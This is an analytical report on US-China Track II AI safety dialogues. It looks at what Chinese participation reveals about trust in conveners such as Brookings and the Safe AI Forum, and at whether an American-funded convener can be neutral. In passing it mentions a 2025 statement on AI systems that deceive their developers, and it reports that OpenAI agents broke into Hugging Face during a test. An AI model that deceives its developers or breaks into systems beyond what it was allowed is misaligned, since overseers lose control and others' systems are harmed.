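A senior vice-president of Baidu and the founder of the AI company HiDream.ai joined the February meeting, which was held by video. According to Timsina, the Wall Street Journal reported on the travel warnings that same Friday. Neither man had to travel for the meeting, though there is no evidence that the organisers chose video for that reason.

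In October, the three participants from companies and funds had backgrounds in green investment, silicon wafers, and banking and airline services. Nobody came from a leading Chinese AI developer, but the American list had nobody from a leading American developer either, so vetting may not be the reason. The participants seem to have noticed the gap, because they recommended including AI companies in future dialogues. They also proposed a separate dialogue on loss of control for leading laboratories and safety experts, and asked the United States to make it easier for Chinese AI and chip scholars to get conference visas.

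### Convener, topic, venue or person?

Officials scrutinize a foreign convener most closely when it wants to hold a meeting in China. The host has to describe the convener's politics and funding, and a 2013 education ministry document, which Zhang cites, calls for strict limits on conferences held by foreign nonprofits. Officials also examine the topic, because a sensitive one involves more ministries and takes longer to approve.

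If the meeting is held abroad, the organizers no longer need approval for the conference, but each guest needs approval to travel. A video meeting may be the easiest way to reach company researchers, if neither their employers nor the authorities require approval for that too.

The 2026 travel restrictions on AI specialists depend mainly on who is travelling. According to press accounts, officials worry that what a specialist knows might reach the United States, and they do not seem to distinguish between trustworthy and suspicious conveners. If a DeepSeek researcher misses a meeting in London, the reason could easily be her knowledge of DeepSeek's models, so her absence would be poor evidence that anyone in Beijing objected to the host.

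## What does Chinese participation reveal about trust in the conveners?

Whether a Chinese expert attends a meeting is weak evidence of whether she trusts the organisers. Chinese experts have attended Brookings' AI dialogue since 2019 and the Safe AI Forum's since 2023, but they may have had reasons other than trust. A guest may want to meet a famous scientist, find out what the Americans are worried about, or represent her country abroad, even if she thinks the convener is on the other side.

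Chinese and American experts could attend these talks for years without trusting each other or the host. In May 2024 experts from the two countries met in Thailand to discuss military AI. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, which does not name the convener, quotes a former senior American official who took part and was sure that every meeting included somebody whose job was to collect information on the Americans. The official didn't mind, because the Americans wanted to get information to Beijing and an intelligence report would carry it there faster. The Americans had also met Pentagon officials before they left and planned to do so again afterwards. Chinese participants could likewise accept being reported on if they wanted to get information to Washington.

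### How far attendance should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. To apply it here, an observer needs to know how often Chinese experts attend when they trust a convener and how often they attend when they don't. Nobody has measured either, so these numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that experts accept 90% of invitations from a convener they trust and 80% from one they merely find useful. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular expert trusts the convener then sees her attend:

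P(trust | attends) = (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.53

An observer who sees a 50% chance that a Chinese official or scholar trusts the conveners should raise that estimate to 53% if the person attends. An observer who starts at 20% should move to 22%. Attendance is weak evidence of trust because it is nearly as common without trust as with it.

Later meetings add little evidence, because an expert who finds the first meeting useful will probably find the next one useful for the same reasons. If the expert came to fourteen meetings and each one were independent evidence, the observer would end up at 84%. The right answer is likely to be much nearer 53%.

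In this example, a refusal is more informative than attendance, since it would lower the observer's estimate that the guest trusts the convener from 50% to 33%. However, Chinese experts often need official permission to attend. If the authorities stopped one in five willing guests, regardless of the guests' views of the convener, an absence would lower the estimate only to 44%. Outsiders also seldom learn of refusals, because conveners publish the names of people who came.

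Better evidence would therefore be behaviour that is unlikely unless participants trust the convener. The dialogues include some examples, but much of this behaviour is better evidence that participants trusted each other than that they trusted the conveners.

### Brookings and CISS

Low trust was one of the reasons for starting this dialogue. Chris Meserole, who helped set it up, described its origins in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a webinar with members of both teams. He recalled talk of an AI arms race in Washington and Beijing around 2018, and his worry that each country would build up its military AI without knowing what the other intended. He also thought that two countries could agree on norms more easily than the whole world could, and that the norms might then spread, as some nuclear norms had.

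Xiao Qian of CISS, who was also there at the beginning, says experts discussed AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in July 2019, and Brookings then approached Fu Ying about a dialogue between China and the United States. The teams first met that October. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation supports the dialogue, traced it instead to a conversation he had with "a very senior leader", whom he did not name.

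The teams had met eleven times by January 2025 and fourteen times by June 2026, according to the CISS report *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They met about once every six months throughout. Official contacts were much less steady. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the U.S. House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled or suspended eight kinds of official exchange with Washington.

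The totals can't show whether anyone postponed a round during those years. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the work in September 2023, told the webinar that substantive dialogue had at one time become increasingly difficult. Xiao said that talks became harder to hold as more sanctions came out. Both blamed the wider relationship rather than Brookings, though they were speaking at a Brookings event.

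A dialogue that survives such a period is better evidence of trust than a single meeting, because either team could easily have let it lapse. Xiao said they continued because both teams thought the subject extremely important and the two countries could not risk a misunderstanding about it. They were also encouraged that the five official nuclear powers had managed to publish a joint glossary of nuclear terms. But she did not cite trust in Brookings as a reason.

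The teams' private work is more revealing. In the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other, including some on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought these memos were among the most useful things the teams did. If each country believes the other doesn't understand the dangers, both have a reason to cut corners and deploy first. The memos helped to remove that reason. They also gave each side a written record of what the other had said, which a wary participant would rather avoid.

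The teams then discussed hypothetical crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, and deliberately made it impossible to tell which country was responsible. When the teams met in person, Chinese and American experts sometimes played on the same side. The Chinese team also wrote some of the scenarios, so Brookings did not control the agenda alone. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar who took part, said the discussion among people from such different backgrounds impressed him most.

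Meserole also credited privacy and shared dinners. The participants agreed at the start not to be very public, and they published nothing for several years. A Chinese scholar who joined them was relying on the Americans to keep quiet, but she could still regard Brookings as an American institution with American interests.

CISS also put work into the project at home. Xiao described a group of more than twenty Chinese experts who contribute to the project and hold their own meetings between rounds, though not all of them attend every round. This work shows that CISS values the subject and isn't taking part just for the travel, but the group would be just as useful to CISS with a different American think tank as its partner.

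The two sides have kept their publications separate. According to the CISS report, each released its own research reports and three reports on AI terminology. China Daily described the first terminology report, from August 2024, as a shared glossary. Publishing separately meant that neither team had to answer for everything the other wrote. This is sensible for people who find each other acceptable, and it requires much less trust than a joint report would.

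In July 2026 David Edelman, another member of the American team, told Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, that the dialogue took place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest" (Brookings, *From Geneva*, 2026). Xiao had told the webinar that the dialogue had built understanding and trust "among our experts". The two statements are compatible, because Edelman meant the governments and Xiao meant the individuals who had been meeting since 2019, and neither man was judging Brookings as a convener.

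The Americans also made only modest claims about the dialogue. Hass said progress was uneven, with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then a sudden improvement. Edelman saw the "total deniability" it gave governments as one of its advantages.

Chinese participants also praise the dialogue mainly for being useful. Sun and Liu's *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* (2024) describes it as one of the earlier dialogues in the field and a place for candid discussion. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), later called Track II an important supplementary channel that could build expert agreement and eventually support official talks. Xiao wrote in the same CISS report that such exchanges reduce misunderstanding, but complained that Washington saw too much of AI governance in terms of containment. She and Lu appeared on the CISS podcast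 *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), which had a segment on whether Track II is "merely talking", so the dialogue apparently has sceptics in China too. These scholars all have ties to CISS and are hardly neutral about its best-known AI project. In these comments they recommend the channel but do not vouch for Brookings' independence.

By September 2026 Xiao was using almost the same argument as Edelman. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) criticised Washington for asking for talks on shared risks while adding sanctions and export controls, and Beijing for not publicly setting out a clear agenda of its own. Xiao also wanted "safe venues", online or in third countries, where experts could disagree openly without political, regulatory or reputational consequences for themselves or their employers. In her account, the danger comes from governments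 and publicity, and she doesn't mention the host's nationality. If other Chinese experts feel the same way, they may care more about whether a convener can protect its guests than whether it is neutral.

The candour also has limits in public. Near the end of the 2025 webinar, a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared. Nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that the United States had published policies on military AI and that the Americans were still waiting for comparable public statements from China. None of the Chinese panellists responded. They may well have been more forthcoming in private, but outsiders can't check.

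### The scientists' dialogues

Chinese scientists helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so they are more than guests of the Safe AI Forum, the charity that organises the meetings. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first meeting with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Yao may have great confidence in Bengio while hardly thinking about the Forum.

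IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists the signatories of its early statements and their employers. The counts in this table include everyone whose listed employer is in mainland China, plus Fu Ying, who is listed without an employer.

| Meeting | Dates | Named partner of the Safe AI Forum | Main subject of the statement | Signatories from mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 31 October 2023 | None | Global action on AI safety | 4 |
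| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | None | Red lines that AI developers must not cross | 13 |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good | 12 |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI systems that deceive their developers | List incomplete |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Not in the list |

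The list marks only Fu Ying as a signatory of the Shanghai statement, although IDAIS describes the statement as the consensus of the dialogue. This is much more likely to reflect incomplete records than a mass refusal to sign.

All four of the Chinese scientists who signed at Ditchley Park signed again in Beijing and Venice. Five of the thirteen who signed in Beijing did not sign in Venice, but this does not indicate that anyone had lost confidence in the Forum. Four of the five came from companies: the chief executives of the AI firms Zhipu and RealAI, ByteDance's head of research and the investor Edward Tian. A busy executive can join a meeting in Beijing much more easily than a three-day one in Italy, and Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, did sign in Venice. The fifth, Huang Tiejun, chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose director signed both times.

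Nathan Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, the Forum's partner in Venice, whose president also signed the statement. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, he compared the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War and placed his hopes in "disinterested scientists". That phrase somewhat idealises the Chinese participants, several of whom have ties to the state. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that Yao has received a public letter of praise from Xi, Xue Lan advises the State Council, and Zeng Yi sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. Fu Ying, the former vice-minister, now leads CISS, and the Beijing Academy is a government-backed research centre.

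These four also helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association, set up in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and America. Singer and colleagues found that its main function was to represent China in international discussions of AI, and thought the government supported it mainly to gain a part in those discussions. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* names Zhou Bowen as one of the association's leaders. He directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which was the Forum's partner in Shanghai.

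This gives the Chinese participants a good reason to attend that has nothing to do with the Forum. Meeting foreign experts is part of their work, and IDAIS brings together many of the most important ones. Fear of AI is another reason. Singer and colleagues believe that the association's experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophe, and Yao told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that humans would be eliminated if they did nothing. Someone who believes that has little reason to be fussy about who organises the meeting.

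Two Chinese institutions were the Forum's partners in Shanghai. Publicly partnering with a foreign charity in their own city is riskier than accepting its invitation to Venice, so it suggests more trust than attendance alone. However, Yao, a founder of the dialogues, is the dean of one of these institutions, which makes its partnership weaker evidence of trust in the Forum.

IDAIS reports that the scientists met senior Chinese officials after both the Beijing and the Shanghai sessions, and that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. This is the organisers' account, and it doesn't name the officials. Even if it is accurate, the officials were enthusiastic about a text by famous scientists and may have had no opinion of the Forum. Other officials were willing to meet the scientists sixteen months later, which suggests that the first meeting hadn't hurt the scientists'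 standing.

Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the Forum as the organiser of IDAIS and reports that its chief executive, Fynn Heide, led a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI in March 2026 for discussions with Yao and others. This visit is more informative about trust than most of the attendance record, because Yao was making time for the Forum's own people and could not have gone to meet Bengio. It is still only weak evidence, since the London meeting was a month away and they may have had a lot to arrange.

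News reports name the Forum less consistently than university websites do. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) credits a photograph of the Venice meeting to the "organizer Safe AI Forum", but the article describes Zhou's talk there without saying who ran the event. The article is about Zhou's idea that safety and performance should improve together, so the reporter probably had no need to mention the Forum. An editor who wanted to conceal the Forum's role would have removed its name from the caption as well.

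In the China Daily article *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, Xu (2025) named Brookings without expressing suspicion and quoted Forrest as the founder of the Minderoo Foundation. Xu did not mention that Minderoo helps pay for the dialogue, so readers could not have held that funding against Brookings.

### What the London statement asked for

Signing a statement is riskier than attending talks, particularly if the statement is inconvenient at home. The London text asked governments to require tests of the most capable models before release, and to delay wider availability where necessary. It called such delays "particularly important for frontier open-weight releases", meaning models that anyone can download, because developers cannot recall them. Yao and Zhang signed it even though Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models.

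They also signed a text that names the United States and China as having a particular duty to coordinate, but does not mention chips or export controls. A Chinese participant who saw the dialogue mainly as a place to fight containment would presumably have wanted the text to address them. The choice of subject may have made the omission easier to accept. Xiao considers misuse by criminals and terrorists the most promising area for cooperation between the two governments, and both can oppose it without conceding anything.

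Changes to a joint statement can reveal what the participants disagreed about. The Tsinghua institute 清华大学智能产业研究院 published the London statement in the English original and an official Chinese translation, which differ in at least two places. The English version defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental bodies that can and want to misuse AI. The Chinese version defines them as actors without a government's authorisation, whose motives may include ideology and money. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English version, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese.

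The definition could matter, for instance in deciding whether a private hacker who works for a government counts, but it is hard to think of a political reason for changing the numbers. Both differences could be there because the translator worked from an earlier draft, so they are poor evidence of a dispute. Successive English drafts, with a record of who asked for each change, would be much better evidence.

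### Carnegie's interviews

The Carnegie Endowment's work on AI shows a different kind of access. Singer and colleagues based their paper on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media articles and Party documents. They described how several groups seemed to compete to become China's AI safety institute, how websites appeared claiming to represent one, and how months of rumours ended with the launch in Paris. Some of the interviewees were presumably Chinese insiders who thought Carnegie worth talking to.

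Giving an interview requires less trust than joining a dialogue. Interviewees choose what to reveal, can leave whenever they like, and may have something to gain. The leaders of a new Chinese association that wants foreign partners would naturally want a respected Washington think tank to describe it correctly. The authors also could not determine the association's exact relationship with the government, which was one of the most important questions. The interviewees may have been holding back, or, as the authors suspect, the relationship may be deliberately vague.

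Carnegie's president at the time, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed the Venice statement alongside the twelve Chinese signatories, who were evidently willing to appear with him. But he was a participant in the Safe AI Forum's meeting, so his signature doesn't show whether they would have accepted Carnegie as the host.

### Behaviour that would distinguish trust from usefulness

Better evidence of trust would be an action that experts take much more often when they trust a convener. Suppose, for illustration, that they take it 40% of the time with a convener they trust and 10% of the time with one they merely find useful. If an observer is initially 50% confident that they trust the convener, seeing the action once should raise his confidence to 80%, nearly as high as seeing fourteen independent attendances would.

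Giving a convener some control over the talks would be one sign of trust. CISS has its own Chinese team, and both sides write scenarios, so neither has to rely on the other to be fair. If CISS let Brookings choose the Chinese participants or settle a disagreement about a text, that would be strong evidence that it trusts Brookings itself. But that is a lot to ask, and few American institutions would give a Chinese partner the same power.

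Sharing bad news early would be another sign of trust. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. If a Chinese laboratory had a similar accident and one of its scientists told an IDAIS meeting before the news came out, she would be trusting the other participants with her career. She would also be showing some trust in the organisers, because she would be relying on their confidentiality rules.

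Attendance is better evidence of trust in the convener when attending is unpopular. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the Venice statement in 2024 together with Tang Jie of Zhipu. Anthropic has since become one of the most disliked AI companies in China. If a scientist at a Chinese company joined a meeting with Anthropic's staff now and let the convener publish her name, she would be taking a risk that Tang did not take in Venice.

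Refusals and withdrawals are also hard to interpret. A professor who declines an invitation may dislike the convener or the subject, or she may have used up her travel allowance. If she leaves after a quarrel about the agenda, doubts about the convener's impartiality are a more likely cause. A request to change a sentence can even be a sign of trust, because someone who expected the organisers to ignore her would have less reason to ask. Brookings and the Safe AI Forum presumably know who declined and what the Chinese participants wanted to change, but they would find it difficult to publish much of this without losing those people's confidence.

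The fairest way to compare two conveners would be to have both invite the same experts to discuss the same subject in the same city. CISS's Munich meetings in February 2026, with Brookings and with the Swiss Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, roughly fit this description. CISS's experts met both, so having an American host did not keep them away, at least on that occasion.

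## Can an American-funded convener credibly claim to be neutral?

Before Fynn Heide co-founded the Safe AI Forum, he helped write a guide to running the kind of meeting the forum now organises. In that guide, *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) recommended that a dialogue favour neither China nor the United States, that people in both countries be able to see this, and that its funding be non-partisan.

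The guide came out on 31 October 2023, the same day as the first IDAIS statement. It admits that its writers had little experience of such dialogues. It draws on handbooks about Track II, the writers' own knowledge of AI policy and the history of earlier meetings, especially the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Its advice is sensible, but nobody had tested it in talks about AI.

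### How the Forum's donors measure up

Guest and colleagues used "non-partisan" mainly to mean that a foundation had no strong ties to a political party and was not particularly hawkish or dovish towards a participating country. Their cautionary example was Pugwash, which took a lot of money from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton and seems to have lost credibility in the United States because people there thought he was biased towards communism.

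The Packard Foundation passes this test fairly easily. Open Philanthropy is a harder case because its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, has personally spent tens of millions of dollars helping Democrats in presidential elections. Open Philanthropy has also funded research on controlling chips, which a Chinese critic could call hawkish. A lenient judge would probably pass it, since it is not a party organization and funds much besides chip research, but a strict one might not.

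The guide's definition leaves out the donor's nationality and beliefs about AI. A foundation with no opinion on China could still want the scientists to conclude that AI might kill everyone. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* lists its two grants to the Forum under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", so Open Philanthropy had a view on the subject of the talks before they began.

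Even with new donors, the Safe AI Forum could not truthfully call itself neutral, because it has a stake of its own. It states in *Our mission* that it aims to "drive global coordination that minimizes extreme AI risks". It could more plausibly claim not to take sides between China and the United States. Brookings cannot claim even that, because it advises the American government.

Fynn Heide's career could also attract suspicion. According to his FAR.AI profile, he used to research Chinese technology policy at several organisations, including the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, which Beijing sanctioned in March 2021. But Tsinghua received him in March 2026, so his old job evidently did not disqualify him.

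### Does a go-between have to be neutral?

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether mediators need to be impartial. Oran Young argued in 1967 that the parties had to see a mediator as having nothing to gain from helping either of them. Saadia Touval argued in 1975 that a mediator could be accepted and succeed without being impartial. In *Which Side Are You On?* (working paper 2002, published 2003), Andrew Kydd went further and argued that a mediator sometimes has to be biased to be believed.

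His model has two countries, here called A and B, dividing something worth 1. A holds 0.6 of it. If they fight, A can expect to end up with 0.4, and each country also pays a cost for fighting. A's cost is 0.3. A doesn't know B's cost, which could be anything from 0 to 0.4, so there is a 50% chance that B would rather fight than accept the present division. The model then has four steps:

1. A mediator privately learns whether B is likely to fight. Her information is right 60% of the time.
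2. She tells A what she has learned, or she lies.
3. A demands a share. It demands less if it thinks B is likely to fight.
4. B accepts the demand, rejects it but keeps the peace, or goes to war.

These are Kydd's own numbers, and his formulas give the following results if A believes what the mediator tells it:

| What the mediator has learned | What she tells A | Share A demands | Chance of war | Her payoff if she only wants peace | Her payoff if she shares A's interests |
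|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B probably won't fight | The truth | 0.50 | 20% | −0.060 | 0.420 |
| B probably won't fight | B probably will | 0.42 | 3% | −0.010 | 0.406 |
| B probably will fight | The truth | 0.42 | 5% | −0.015 | 0.401 |
| B probably will fight | B probably won't | 0.50 | 30% | −0.090 | 0.380 |

A mediator who only wants peace does better by telling A that B will fight, whatever she has learned about B. A can work this out, so it ignores her, even when she is telling the truth. A mediator who shares A's interests does better by being honest, whether or not B will fight. She wants A to get more if it can do so safely, so A can believe her when she advises caution.

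The mediator's bias has to be moderate. In this example, she must care about A's share about 0.8 to 1.4 times as much as A does. If she cared more, she would urge A to take risks that A would rather avoid. B may accept her despite her bias if refusing a mediator would suggest that B had a weakness to hide.

Kydd illustrated the argument with two wars. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, told Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. He was right, but he sympathised with Britain and they did not believe him. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Slobodan Milošević to give up Kosovo, partly by convincing him that NATO might invade. Russia was friendly to Serbia, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the threat. Two cases can't prove the theory, and Milošević may also have given in because NATO had been bombing Serbia for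 more than two months.

An organiser of an AI dialogue who mainly wants a signed statement could tell the Chinese scientists that the Americans will walk out unless the statement includes a sentence about open-weight models. She has a reason to say this even if it is false, and a reason to tell the Americans that the Chinese will walk out unless the sentence is dropped. The Chinese scientists would do better to ask a colleague who shares their interests whether the threat is real. This is an argument for having a partner on each side, as in the Brookings and CISS dialogue, instead of one neutral organiser.

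### Replies to Kydd

Kydd acknowledged that an unbiased mediator might be honest to protect her reputation. But lies are hard to catch, because if one side lowers its demand and there is no war, nobody learns whether the other would have fought. Conveners are easier to check, because their guests can ask each other in person.

He also thought that an unbiased expert could be useful when both sides are uncertain about the same facts. This fits the scientists' dialogues well, because nobody in Beijing or Washington knows for certain whether a future model will deceive its developers. An organiser who brings good research on the question helps both sides, but she has to choose which research to bring, and an organisation that exists to reduce extreme risks may favour papers with alarming findings.

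Kydd's later article, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, considers mediators who try to persuade two parties to trust each other, which is closer to what conveners do. Such a mediator is ineffective if she is biased towards one side or cares only about cooperation. In a single round, she is credible only if she cares about the issue, holds a moderate position and does not stand to lose too much from conflict. A wish to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for a limited amount of bias. A convener therefore can't use Kydd's work as a general excuse for favouring one side.

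Other research is somewhat more encouraging for American conveners. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues build on Kydd's model to argue that mediators from democracies have more to lose by lying because their press is more likely to expose them. This applies less to private dialogues, which journalists don't attend. In *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*, Carnevale and Choi cite laboratory research and anecdotes to argue that a mediator closer to one side can succeed, especially if she acts even-handedly.

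Peter Jones, who has run many Track II meetings and written a handbook on them, recommends that facilitators be impartial but not neutral, according to Guest and colleagues. He means that a facilitator should treat everyone fairly but may express strong views. The guide also recommends that facilitators be open about their motives, because participants who discover them later will lose trust. This approach suits the Forum much better than neutrality, because the Forum can tell its Chinese guests that it fears extreme AI risks and still run a fair meeting.

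Jones also gives an example of what a facilitator can do without taking a side. In one dialogue, each group thought its own country's politics were messy and the other's were orderly, so each was waiting for the other to act first. He broke the deadlock by pointing out the contradiction.

In FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Tsinghua scientist Zhang Ya-Qin called the IDAIS statements a "critical and credible source of references" for many governments, including China's. The Forum was still a FAR.AI project at the time, so he evidently didn't think it had to be a separate charity for its work to be credible. But Zhang had helped convene the dialogues, and he was praising their statements rather than the organiser's neutrality.

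Kydd's theory also leaves out much of a convener's power. His mediator carries messages between parties who can make a deal, whereas Track II participants talk to each other directly and can't make a deal for their governments. The convener's influence comes from choosing the guests, the subject and often the people who write the first draft. Bias in these choices is harder to notice than a false message, because nobody knows what the uninvited experts would have said. Kydd's argument that a biased mediator is useful because she tells the truth doesn't justify a biased guest list.

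### Equal rules, unequal freedom

A convener can be impartial by inviting equal numbers of Chinese and American guests and giving them the same speaking time, say over the agenda and promise of confidentiality. The Chinese guests may still be less free to speak. Some need permission to come, and some have to report on the meeting when they get home. The convener chooses the Americans itself. They may have company secrets to protect, but they can usually criticise their own government at much less risk.

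Guest and colleagues expected that Chinese participants would on average have closer connections to their government, and that this might limit what they could say. Soviet scientists at Pugwash had been in a similar position.

Most organisers rely on the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule can keep a scientist's name out of the newspapers, but it is much less useful against an employer who requires a detailed report. Guest and colleagues thought that hiding participants' identities from governments was neither possible nor desirable.

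The American side is not a fair sample either. The guide recommends guests who want to solve the problem and can look beyond official positions. Such guests make for a better meeting, but the Americans among them are likely to be people who already worry about AI. A Chinese guest could overestimate how many people in Washington agree with these Americans. But the guide also recommends inviting people with different attitudes to the other countries. A convener who followed this advice would sometimes invite an American who supports chip controls, even if that made the discussion less friendly.

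When everyone has to approve a joint statement, the participants with the least room to compromise may have the most influence on the text. If the Chinese scientists cannot accept a sentence about their government, the Americans must either drop the sentence or go without a statement.

A convener can reduce the problem by letting every guest comment anonymously in writing, consult people at home before signing, and stay off the published list. These rules would help Chinese guests more, but they are impartial because everyone can use them. The convener should also not present a guest's silence as agreement.

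### What a convener can promise

| Promise | Can the convener keep it? | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides can add and block agenda items | Yes, and the guests can check | The convener may have chosen the general subject before inviting anyone |
| It will name its donors and the amounts they gave | Yes, if it accepts only donors who agree to this | Readers still can't tell whether it shapes its work to please them |
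| It will not tell governments who said what | Mostly | Guests may do so, and the law may compel the convener |
| Everyone can speak freely | No | It does not control what happens to guests at home |
| The meeting shows what Chinese experts think | No | It hears only from experts who could come and wanted to |
| It is neutral | No, if it exists to reduce AI risk or advises one government | A fair procedure does not remove its stake |

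Conveners need to be most careful when they promise not to tell governments what guests said. Chinese law may require a report to the police after a workshop on the mainland. In the United States, a congressional committee can subpoena a charity's records. Brookings and the people it invites also routinely talk to American officials. A convener could truthfully promise not to tell any government who said what unless the law compels it to, and to warn guests beforehand about any report it has to file.

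### Remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy is for the Forum to find other donors. It would need about $720,000 from them, on top of Packard's grants, to reduce Open Philanthropy's share of its known funding to half.

This isn't much money for a large foundation, but few of the big donors in this field are obviously more neutral. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety at $400 million in 2025 and forecasts $1 billion in 2026. It also forecasts $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which also has roots in effective altruism, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose money comes from an AI company. A convener might do better with old foundations like Packard that support science or diplomacy in general.

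Non-American donors can also have ties that weaken a convener's claim to neutrality. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian engineer who helped build Skype, is one of the best-known funders of AI safety outside the United States. He was an early investor in Anthropic, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, and Estonia is a NATO member. A Chinese critic would probably find his money little more reassuring than Moskovitz's.

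Chinese money would do more to balance the funding. Each side could pay for its own guests' travel, or the Chinese partner could pay for meetings in China. But a Chinese university that pays may expect more control over who comes, and American politicians may ask why an American charity is taking Chinese money.

A donor firewall is easier to set up. The convener could publish grant agreements that forbid donors to choose guests, see drafts or attend without an invitation. It would lose donors who want more influence, and the firewall couldn't change why a donor chose the organisers in the first place. A convener can also refuse some kinds of money. *Our funding*, published by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, rules out any money from political parties and primary funding from governments or companies, but still allows smaller government or company contributions.

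Published accounts would let people check some of this. The *Initiative Committee* list from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking programme, is a good model. It gives the year, source, amount and purpose of each gift, and names both the organisation and the legal entity that receives the money. A list like this would have shown who held the Forum's money while the Forum was still part of FAR.AI. But it would also give hostile readers in both countries names to attack, and a donor who wants anonymity will give elsewhere.

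Some organisers would rather register in a third country. *AI Governance Exchange (focus on China, AI safety), Seed Funding*, Yuanyuan Sun's appeal for money before an April 2025 conference in Singapore, proposed a nonprofit there to connect Chinese and Western experts. Its two-person team called Singapore a "neutral hub" and claimed that being there gave them "independence from both US and Chinese government controls". They declined fiscal sponsorship because they believed it would require them to register as an American entity.

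The team expected the legal set-up to cost about $5,000, including $1,500 for a local nominee director and $500 for a virtual office. With these arrangements, a nonprofit can be registered in Singapore while its staff and donors live elsewhere. The team was raising money on Manifund, an American site, and had collected $12,365 of its $20,000 goal. It also hoped its work would help shape China's policy on existential risk from AI, so it had a stake in the outcome wherever it registered.

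Being based in Singapore has advantages. The team pointed out that many Chinese and American researchers cannot easily visit each other's countries but can meet there, and a Singaporean body is further from the American government than one in Washington. But Singapore has its own law against foreign interference, and Beijing stopped two founders of Manus from travelling even though the company had moved there. Moving would also create a problem for an American convener's donors, who generally can't take a tax deduction for gifts made directly to foreign charities.

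Inviting more countries does not automatically balance a meeting. Guest and colleagues noted that of the ten countries producing the most AI research, India was the only one besides the United States and China that was not a clear American ally. If a convener invited the leading scientists from all ten, eight of the countries represented would be the United States and its allies.

### Suspicion in Washington

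American politicians also have suspicions about nonprofits and China. In February 2026, the House Ways and Means Committee held a hearing on foreign money in American nonprofits. Its Republican chairman, Jason Smith, accused tax-exempt groups with foreign donors of stirring up violence and unrest, according to The Star's *China and Trump targeted in House hearing on foreign influence* (2026). The concern extended beyond AI. ICNL's *FARA Congressional Investigations*, which tracks such inquiries, lists letters from the same month about protests against immigration raids and about China's alleged influence on American climate groups.

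By the summer the politicians had moved on to AI. Three Republican chairmen asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for information on foreign campaigns against American data centres, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts*. E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition* reported that Donald Trump, when asked whether he was worried that China was funding the opposition, said he wasn't.

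On 21 July six members of the House asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that try to influence AI policy (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked whether foreign governments were using nonprofits to hide their involvement, and whether groups that campaign on data centres or export controls should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. This law covers people who do political work in the United States at the request or direction of a foreign government or other foreign principal. In September the Republican chairmen Smith and John Moolenaar urged the tax authorities to look into tax-exempt groups over the data centre campaign (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*).

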